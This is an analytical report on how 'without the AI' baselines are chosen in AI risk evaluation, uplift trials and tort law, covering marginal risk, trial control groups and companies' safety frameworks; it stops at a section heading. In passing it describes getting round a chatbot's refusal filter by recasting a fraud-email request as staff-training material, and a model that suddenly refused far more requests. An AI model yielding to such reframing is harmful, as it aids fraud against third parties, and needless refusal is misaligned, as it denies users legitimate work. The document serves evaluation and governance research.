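# What "without the AI" means: choosing the baseline in safety evaluation and in liability law

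## Harm as a comparison, and the four choices that fix the baseline

A baseline is the state of the world used for comparison with an actual or predicted outcome. Anyone who claims that an AI system caused harm or raised a risk relies on one, because the claim is that things went worse than they would have without the system. Developers set baselines when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Researchers build them into experiments on whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work, and courts apply them when they ask whether a defendant's carelessness caused an injury. These baselines differ, so people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether the AI caused any harm.

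Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write an email to a company's bookkeeper in which he poses as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The bookkeeper believes the email and sends $40,000. The fraudster could instead have used a template from a website, or a rival company's chatbot, which would have written an equally good email. An email based on the template would have looked a little odd, and the bookkeeper would have sent only $5,000 before calling the real supplier.

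Whether the chatbot caused the company's $40,000 loss depends on the baseline. If we remove the chatbot's answer and put nothing in its place, there is no email and no loss, so the chatbot caused all of it. If we remove the answer but leave the fraudster's other options alone, the rival chatbot writes the email and the company loses the same amount, so the first chatbot made no difference. If we remove every chatbot, the fraudster falls back on the template, so chatbots as a class caused $35,000 of the loss.

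Each of these answers rests on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of when such a statement is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from his 1973 theory. Lewis held that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some possible world with both A and C resembles the actual world more closely than any world with A but not C does. For causal questions, he typically held the past fixed until just before the imagined change and let events run on from there.

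In the fraud case, that rule fairly clearly implies that the closest world in which this chatbot does not answer still contains the rival and the website, since removing them too would depart further from what happened. Someone who compares the crime with a world that has no chatbots at all has therefore changed the condition from "if this chatbot had not answered" to "if there were no chatbots". That comparison is legitimate, but anyone who uses it should say so.

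The statistician Paul Holland wrote the comparison as a subtraction in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), and with the labels changed it reads:

effect = Y(actual) − Y(baseline)

Y is the outcome of interest on some scale, such as dollars lost, deaths, or the probability of an attack. Y(actual) is its value in the world that contains the AI system. Y(baseline) is the value it would have had, for the same person or company, in the world chosen for comparison. The three verdicts on the fraud are 40,000 − 0, 40,000 − 40,000 and 40,000 − 5,000. As Holland stressed, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and "A causes B" nearly always implies "rather than some alternative to A." The company's bank statement shows Y(actual), but Y(baseline) depends on which comparison world is chosen.

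Philosophers define harm in much the same way. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) states formally in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The account has a well-known problem with cases in which a backup would have done the same damage. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes this problem to judging every act by one criterion, even though a situation raises a particular question and only some alternatives are relevant to it. That diagnosis fits the fraud well. A legislature considering restrictions on all chatbots and a judge deciding one company's fault face different questions, and there is no reason for them to use the same imagined world.

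### Absolute and marginal risk

For future harm, the same subtraction distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of a harm, while marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model and the risk in a stated baseline. Suppose analysts put the chance of a crippling attack on a hospital network this year at 6% with a new model on the market and 5% without it. The absolute risk of an attack of that severity is then 6%, and the model's marginal risk is one percentage point.

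A rule can limit either absolute or marginal risk. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example of a marginal limit, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The hospital model passes if that limit is two points. It fails if absolute risk is capped at 4%, but the risk was already above 4% before anyone released the model, so the developer could fairly complain of being held responsible for a danger that others had created. The hospitals still face a 6% risk, regardless of who created it.

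Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on their total probability. Measuring marginal risk also guards against false alarms. For example, an openly released language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined seven earlier analyses of misuse and found that six left out part of what a claim about marginal risk requires. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

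If a harm cannot occur without AI, its marginal risk compared with a world without AI equals its absolute risk, because there is nothing to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no non-AI baseline.

### The four choices

"Without the AI" leaves four choices open: what the comparison removes, what replaces it, the date of the baseline, and whether only one developer's conduct changes or every developer's does. Every method in this field fixes all four, though often nobody writes the choices down.

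The thing removed can be as small as one answer or as large as all AI. It can also be a single model or the lack of a single safeguard, and these two are easy to confuse. Suppose the fraudster's chatbot should have had a filter that refuses requests of this kind. With the filter in place, the chatbot would still be running, and a fraudster who met a refusal could describe the email as material for staff training and ask again. The missing filter may therefore have made no difference, even if the chatbot made a great deal. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, makes a similarly narrow comparison. In the careful version of its but-for test described in Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009), one corrects the defendant's conduct just enough to make it non-negligent, "changing nothing else," and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened.

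Experimenters remove far more to create their baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with novices whom the researchers blocked from using any. The first group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI side by side. The difference between the groups therefore measures the models' combined contribution and doesn't show how much any one company's models contributed.

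People who lose a tool usually use something else, so the baseline has to include a substitute. The control group in that experiment kept Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Kapoor and colleagues allow a wider range of substitutes, including web search, models available only through the developer's own interface, and arrangements that do not yet exist. They also include existing defenses in the baseline, such as email filters, which catch some deceptive messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. When an AI system takes over a task inside an organization, the natural substitute is whatever did the task before. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing such replacements, defines marginal risk as the difference between the two.

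Whether an act counts as harmful can depend on the substitute it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80 patients in 100 live. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, while the risky drug harms 10 in 100, because half of the 20 people it kills would have recovered without treatment.

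The result changes if the risky drug is the standard treatment and we judge the mild drug against it. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die on the mild drug, the risky drug would have saved about 16, assuming that its success is independent of how a patient fares on the mild one. By this measure the mild drug harms about 16 patients in 100, although it harmed none in the earlier comparison and neither the drug nor its death rate has changed. Richens and colleagues therefore define harm relative to a "default action" that the analyst must name. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and the standard clinical policy for judging a negligent medical decision.

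The baseline's date matters because the available tools accumulate over time. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, a company can fix its baseline at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjust it, or it can ask what its model adds to whatever exists at release. A pre-AI baseline includes search engines, books and ordinary software but no modern AI models, while a current-tools baseline includes everything already available, including other developers' models. Suppose the risk of some attack was 1% in 2023 and the best model of each later year added one percentage point. The 2026 model would then add one point relative to current tools and three relative to 2023, so a limit of two points would allow its release under the current-tools baseline but not under the 2023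 baseline. Developers have not consistently said which baseline they use, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies.

The last choice is how many people behave differently in the imagined world. A company deciding on a release usually varies only its own conduct and assumes its rivals' conduct stays the same. At the other extreme, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world with no significant use of AI to one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully.

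These can differ widely, as an argument on the forum LessWrong showed. The post *Marginal risk is BS* objected to marginal risk as an accepted standard for the whole industry, more than to any one company's use of it. It argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, using an example with invented numbers in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and each has a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the result is fatal 90% of the time, so the total risk is 89.28%. With one fewer developer, the risk is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. Removing one developer therefore lowers the risk by 2.88 percentage points,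 about a thirty-first of the total, although removing all three would eliminate it.

The commenter's result depends heavily on the race. If three systems each carried a separate 1% chance of disaster, withdrawing one would remove about a third of the danger, much as the post's author supposed. Either way, we can conclude little about the conduct of all the developers from a verdict on one of them.

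The table compares five methods on the four choices. Uplift, in the first row, is how much better people with an AI system perform a task than a control group does. An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that reduces its reward when it changes the world relative to a baseline.

| Method | What it removes | What fills the gap | Date of the baseline | Whose conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
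| Uplift trials | All language models | Search engines, videos and other web pages | The weeks of the trial | Every developer's, but only for the control group |
| Company misuse thresholds | The new model, or all AI | Search engines and textbooks, or everything on the market | A fixed year, or the day of release | Usually one developer's |
| Comparison with human workers | The AI system in one job | The person or process that did the job before | The time of the switch | One operator's |
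| Impact penalties | One agent's action | A default action, often doing nothing | The moment of the action, or the start of the task | One agent's |
| But-for test | The defendant's lapse in care, and no more | The same conduct with reasonable care | The moment of the lapse | The defendant's alone |

A model could thus show large uplift in a trial while its developer wins in court. The two findings would not conflict, because the researchers compared using the model with having no model at all, while the court considered what would have happened if the developer had not made one careless omission.

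### Why nobody can observe the baseline

Nobody can observe the second world, however carefully it is specified. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, meaning that we cannot observe, for the same unit, both the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the old one. Even flicking a light switch on and off tests its effect only if we assume that the bulb was not flickering by itself. In the fraud, the bookkeeper read one email on one morning. Sending the rival chatbot's version a week later would test a bookkeeper who has already lost $40,000 and is likely to be more careful.

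There are two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to estimate an average effect rather than the effect in a single case, by giving the AI system to some people and withholding it from others, as a randomized trial does. The other is to argue that the case resembles situations whose outcomes are known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses this second method when it bases its baselines on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment.

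Averages leave out much about individuals. In the medical example, 80% of patients survive on each drug, but one of the drugs kills people who would otherwise have lived. Researchers could not discover this by counting survivors, however large the trial, and would have to know how the drugs work.

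## The control group in uplift trials

In an uplift trial, the control group represents the world without the AI system. Researchers must decide what that world includes, and their decisions vary. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies. Some had limited their control group to basic web search, while others had let it consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee mentioned trials of the coding assistant Copilot. Programmers already had editors that completed lines of code, so those trials measure what Copilot adds to such an editor.

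### How researchers build a world without AI

Active Site, a research organization, ran the largest public trial of laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The 153 participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they would join, so both groups started with similar skill in using AI.

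An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the web. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. If people had chosen their own group, the more ambitious ones might have picked the models, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of ambition from the effect of the models.

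The control group's rules define the baseline. People in the group could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps in both groups because advice from a stranger would have been another kind of outside help. This baseline is therefore narrower than the world before chatbots, when a beginner could write to a scientist.

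The participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks resembled stages in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence but used harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant passed all three core tasks.

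The estimate is the success rate in the group with AI minus the rate in the control group. It measures the effect of access to the models, whether or not people use them well. Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the group the statistician had assigned them to, including people who quit early or barely used the models.

The estimate is also specific to the population, models and period studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to replace the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual. Described that way, the Active Site trial estimated how access to mid-2025 models from three companies affected laboratory success among Boston-area beginners, compared with access to the web alone.

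### What the Active Site trial found

Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about three times in four.

The table gives each task's result as a difference and as a ratio. The 95% intervals show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

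| Outcome | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring out liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
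| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The tasks rank differently in the two columns. Keeping cells alive had the largest absolute gain, but its ratio is only 1.25 because more than half of the control group also succeeded. Measuring RNA had the highest ratio in the table, although the gain was less than four points. There were eight successes with models (about 10%) and five without (about 7%). That result could be reported as a 58% increase to alarm the public, or as about four extra successes per hundred people to reassure it.

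The absolute difference is how many more people succeed. The ratio is useful for applying a result to people with a different starting rate, but only if we assume the ratio stays the same. For example, a 1.4-fold increase raises a success rate of 5% to 7% and one of 50% to 70%.

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in the control group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the main outcome. The interval for that outcome runs from a large hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

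Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above one. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other results also suggest that language models helped. People with access to them succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02), and a larger share of them got as far as each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

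Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models kept cells alive, compared with 62.5% of those without, which was also a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But this comparison excludes people after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike, and the team did not correct for running several tests. The trial supports a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 and makes a very large one unlikely. It provides little evidence about models released since then.

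### Why similar control groups gave different answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same baseline and found a much larger effect. Beginners answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web but not use language models. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to more than 17% with them.

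The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level. That is still above the top of the Active Site trial's pooled interval, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the gap.

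A much smaller laboratory study falls in between. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT and the web, and five had only the web. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product.

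A likely reason for the gap between the two larger studies is that a model could do more of the computer-based task by itself than of the laboratory task. On a computer-based question, it can supply the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them, so a participant who copied the model's answer would often have done well. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells. Both groups in the Active Site trial had access to YouTube and named it as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

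The result of an uplift trial also depends on how close the control group's own tools come to the answer. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper on which the task was based. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding the right source. This is plausible but unproven, because they also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help.

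In the Los Alamos trial, an expert offered help to participants in either group who got stuck, so the baseline included a human teacher as well as the web. Most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room for ChatGPT to make a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that an uplift trial needs a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard, because a real effect is just as difficult to detect when almost everybody in both groups fails.

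### How AI gets into the control group

Keeping AI away from a control group has become harder because search engines now show AI answers above their results. The Active Site team used firewalls on the laptops and the network to block these answers and all known chatbots. Zhang and colleagues had participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. Neither method removes ordinary web pages that people wrote with AI. Few people outside a study now search without AI answers, so researchers increasingly have to recreate the conditions that a web-only group represents.

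Some participants in the control group also break the rules and use AI. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger worry in uplift trials than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI at least once, 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change the conclusions.

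If a share c of the control group breaks the rules and gets the full benefit of AI, the measured effect is (1 − c) times the true effect. Suppose the true effect was ten points. With four rule-breakers in 76, the trial would have measured about 9.5 points, or about 8.5 if the seven who gave no answer had also cheated. Cheating on that scale could not have hidden a large effect. Researchers can reduce the error by monitoring the control group's computers, or by offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to violations and the analysts can exclude their results.

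Blocking access to AI during a trial cannot remove what people learned from it beforehand. A student who spent the previous year asking a chatbot about biology brings that knowledge into the control group, which makes the models look less useful than they have been. But someone who has come to rely on AI may search the web less skillfully than a similar person would have in 2020, which would make the models look more useful than they are. Because a trial withdraws access for only a few weeks, it estimates the effect of access now, among people who already live with AI, rather than how the same people would perform if these systems had never been invented.

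The AI side of the comparison can change too. The Active Site participants gained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the trial. Everyone with access to models got them on the same day, so the comparison stayed fair, but it measured the effect of a changing set of models. Companies can also alter a model without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing far more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

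Whether a model's safeguards are on determines which version of "the AI" a trial tests. The Active Site team used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it measured what the models could contribute with those filters off. Zhang and colleagues studied models with their safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants who used them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Refusals therefore seem to have hindered that group little. If the safeguards worked better, the same trial could find no uplift from a model that would help a great deal with them disabled.

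### Beginners, experts and people as their own controls

Many of these trials test beginners, and critics can reasonably object that beginners are the wrong people to worry about. A beginner may not notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can judge a model's suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, so a trained person with bad intentions might gain more from the same model. Beginners may also be poor at using AI. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. In an essay for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, a co-author of the trial acknowledged that it directly tested only one threat and called for pilot studies with experts.

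The best argument for testing beginners is that there are so many of them. If AI gives ordinary people skills that used to take years of training, more people could attempt something dangerous, which is the concern Zhang and colleagues raise. Experts can already carry out established procedures, so a trial that used them would leave experts little room to improve. A trial of experts needs new problems, and the essay for METR concedes that success on new problems is hard to define. Both kinds of trial are needed because finding no effect among beginners is little evidence of how AI would affect a team of virologists.

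Experts are also scarce, and their abilities differ widely. With ten in each group, a trial might mostly measure which group happened to get the better experts. A within-person design reduces this problem by having each expert do some tasks with AI and others without. Suppose one expert scores 70 with AI and 60 without, and another scores 40 with AI and 30 without. The experts are 30 points apart, but comparing each expert's two scores shows that both gained ten points with AI.

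This design has a weakness of its own because people remember what a model taught them in earlier tasks. It works best with many separate tasks and poorly for a skill that people learn once. The order in which people work with and without the model also matters. Zhang and colleagues used this design with ten of their beginners, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern rather than at random.

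*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial Amazon ran on one of its models before release. People with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group had only a traditional web search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, so Amazon could also compare the same people with and without the model. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

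The comparison between the first and second days is weaker than the comparison between groups. The control group did not return for a second day, so we cannot tell how much its plans would have improved with more time and the same search engine. Any gain from revision therefore combines the model's help with the benefit of another day's work.

Readers of developers' reports often can't make this check. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents that companies publish about their models, often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something in detail. Yet companies act on the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

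### When people will not work without AI

METR's trials of software developers used the within-person design with experts. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) recounts that allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

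METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). But the researchers considered these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to join a study that would make them work without AI.

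Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most makes a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take two hours each. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%, from 80 hours to 72. The 10% figure is correct for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

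METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR judged from interviews and surveys that developers' growing expectations of AI were the main cause, and that its estimates probably understate the real benefit. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because pay and AI tools changed at the same time.

Each possible response has drawbacks. Researchers could pay more or run shorter trials. They could assign fixed tasks so that nobody can hold back the ones best suited to AI, though these may look less like real work. They could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would make recruitment even harder. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies could stagger the launch of a new product and compare early users with people still waiting. No one would have to give anything up, although people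 waiting for one AI product can usually use another.

METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two Anthropic models, so nobody had to work without AI. It randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result cannot show how much either model adds to unaided work.

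Researchers who compare each new model only with a recent one may lose sight of the total change. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. If three successive models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the model before, each trial would measure only that 1.8-fold speed-up, but the total would be almost sixfold, provided that the task and the people stayed comparable.

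## Which tools the baseline already contains: company thresholds and statutes

An uplift trial produces two success rates, perhaps 30% for beginners with a model and 12% for beginners without it. Someone then has to decide whether a gain of 18 points is too much and whether 12% was the right baseline. The leading AI developers have put their answers in safety frameworks, public documents that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the European Union's Code of Practice now requires its signatories to maintain one, and California requires large developers to publish one.

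### How a test result becomes a decision

The sequence in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. Before release, every covered model takes a set of automated tests. Staff choose a cut-off score for each test in advance, and a model that scores above it may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group can judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study. A model that reaches the threshold called High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

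The baseline is part of the threshold's definition, but it also has to inform the cut-off score. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The model adds little if beginners with a search engine answer 65%, but it may add a great deal if they answer only 20%. An automated test runs only the model, so someone must already have measured how well people do without the model's help.

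Some thresholds have no baseline. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, so applying it doesn't require an estimate of what hackers could do without the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, by contrast, does use a baseline, as do most companies' misuse thresholds.

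### What each company treats as already available

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set its misuse threshold at a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe compared with a world without large language models. The baseline included search engines and textbooks but not other advanced AI systems, so a new Anthropic model could still have crossed the threshold if a rival chatbot already gave the same dangerous help.

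The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. This threshold doesn't specify a baseline. The threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would "otherwise" require a well-funded team to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, so Anthropic's baseline now includes some language models.

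OpenAI uses an earlier year, 2021, in two places. To decide which dangers to track, it asks whether a harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry then requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)", and this assistance must be enough for novices to create known threats. Because the baseline gives novices unlimited access to the older tools, a model that only helps them find the same information faster adds nothing. The tools of 2021 included OpenAI's own GPT-3, but it was too weak to make much difference.

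OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria. Meta also had a "net new" test in February 2025, but with the opposite baseline. Meta's test did not refer to 2021, and the Frontier Model Forum interpreted the existing tools in that test to include other companies' frontier models.

Meta's thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached the highest threshold only if the attack would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be unique, so neither would reach that threshold. If one company then withdrew its model, the other company's unchanged model could reach it.

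Microsoft's February 2025 framework measured "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon's framework, from the same month, referred to "material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues think those tools might include other companies' models, but the wording is ambiguous.

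### What changed by 2026

Amazon's 2025 text is still its only version in Zhu's collection, which covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Microsoft issued a new version of its framework in February 2026. It now plans to review the framework at least every twelve months, where it had promised every six. That matters for a baseline that moves with the market, because the market can change a lot in a year. Zhu counted 21 material changes in Microsoft's revision, and the company's change log clearly identified only three of them.

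Meta renamed its framework in April 2026 and changed what follows from a "high" risk rating. Previously, Meta was not to release such a model, but it can now do so with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. An earlier edit is more relevant to the baseline. Zhu found that in March 2025 Meta replaced the file without changing its version number and deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered. After that edit, the framework no longer applied to a model that equaled the best existing ones without surpassing them.

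OpenAI has kept its 2021 baseline in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The second of that framework's three risk tiers uses the High threshold's wording, and the lowest tier includes models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

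Companies also use baselines to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 it replaced the dates and the number with "historical rates", in an update it described as sharpening its definitions. The new phrase allows the baseline to rise, because if AI tools make 2026 an unusually fast year, an assessment in 2028 could count 2026 as part of the historical rate.

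Suppose that research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and that the tools kept it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research relative to a world without the tools, even though the pace matches the past trend. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross its threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible for that purpose, but it means that AI can make a large causal contribution to research without crossing the threshold.

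Readers can easily miss such changes. In eight revisions that companies explained in some form, Zhu found that 64% of material changes did not appear clearly in the company's own account. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the documents independently, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Why companies compare at all

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues contributed most to the case for judging models by marginal risk in this field, in a 2024 debate about openly released models. Banning a model that only repeats public information removes its benefits without reducing the danger. A ban may also distract from measures that would reduce harm whichever tool a criminal uses.

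Their framework for the comparison has six parts, so it is not an easy way to clear a model. The fraud from the start of this report can illustrate them. First, the analyst names the threat and the people behind it, such as criminals who pose as suppliers in emails to small companies. Second, the analyst establishes how much money this fraud took before the models existed, and third, how much of the fraud spam filters and bank checks already stopped. Fourth, the analyst gives evidence that the model adds something, perhaps by comparing how often people fall for emails written with and without it. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily people could defend against the addition. A bookkeeper who calls the supplier on a known number is safe however well the email reads. Sixth, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that criminals would use the model at all.

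An estimate of marginal risk is a fuller comparison than the companies' thresholds because it includes defenses as well as the tools, research and information that the thresholds mention. A chatbot could write far better scam emails than a template provides and still cause no extra losses if banks stopped the payments as reliably as before. The better emails would count toward a threshold based on the quality of the help, but they wouldn't raise an estimate of marginal risk. Companies do consider defenses, but usually later, when they decide whether a model that has crossed a threshold is safe to release.

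When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework in early 2024, they found little evidence that open models added to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws, but they found a more serious added risk from fake intimate images of real people. The software finding shows how quickly such findings can become outdated, given what Astra could do by September 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the case for comparing open models with existing tools, but adds that a comparison at release does not show how much harm can follow. It also reports that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

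### Whether the baseline contains AI, and whether it moves

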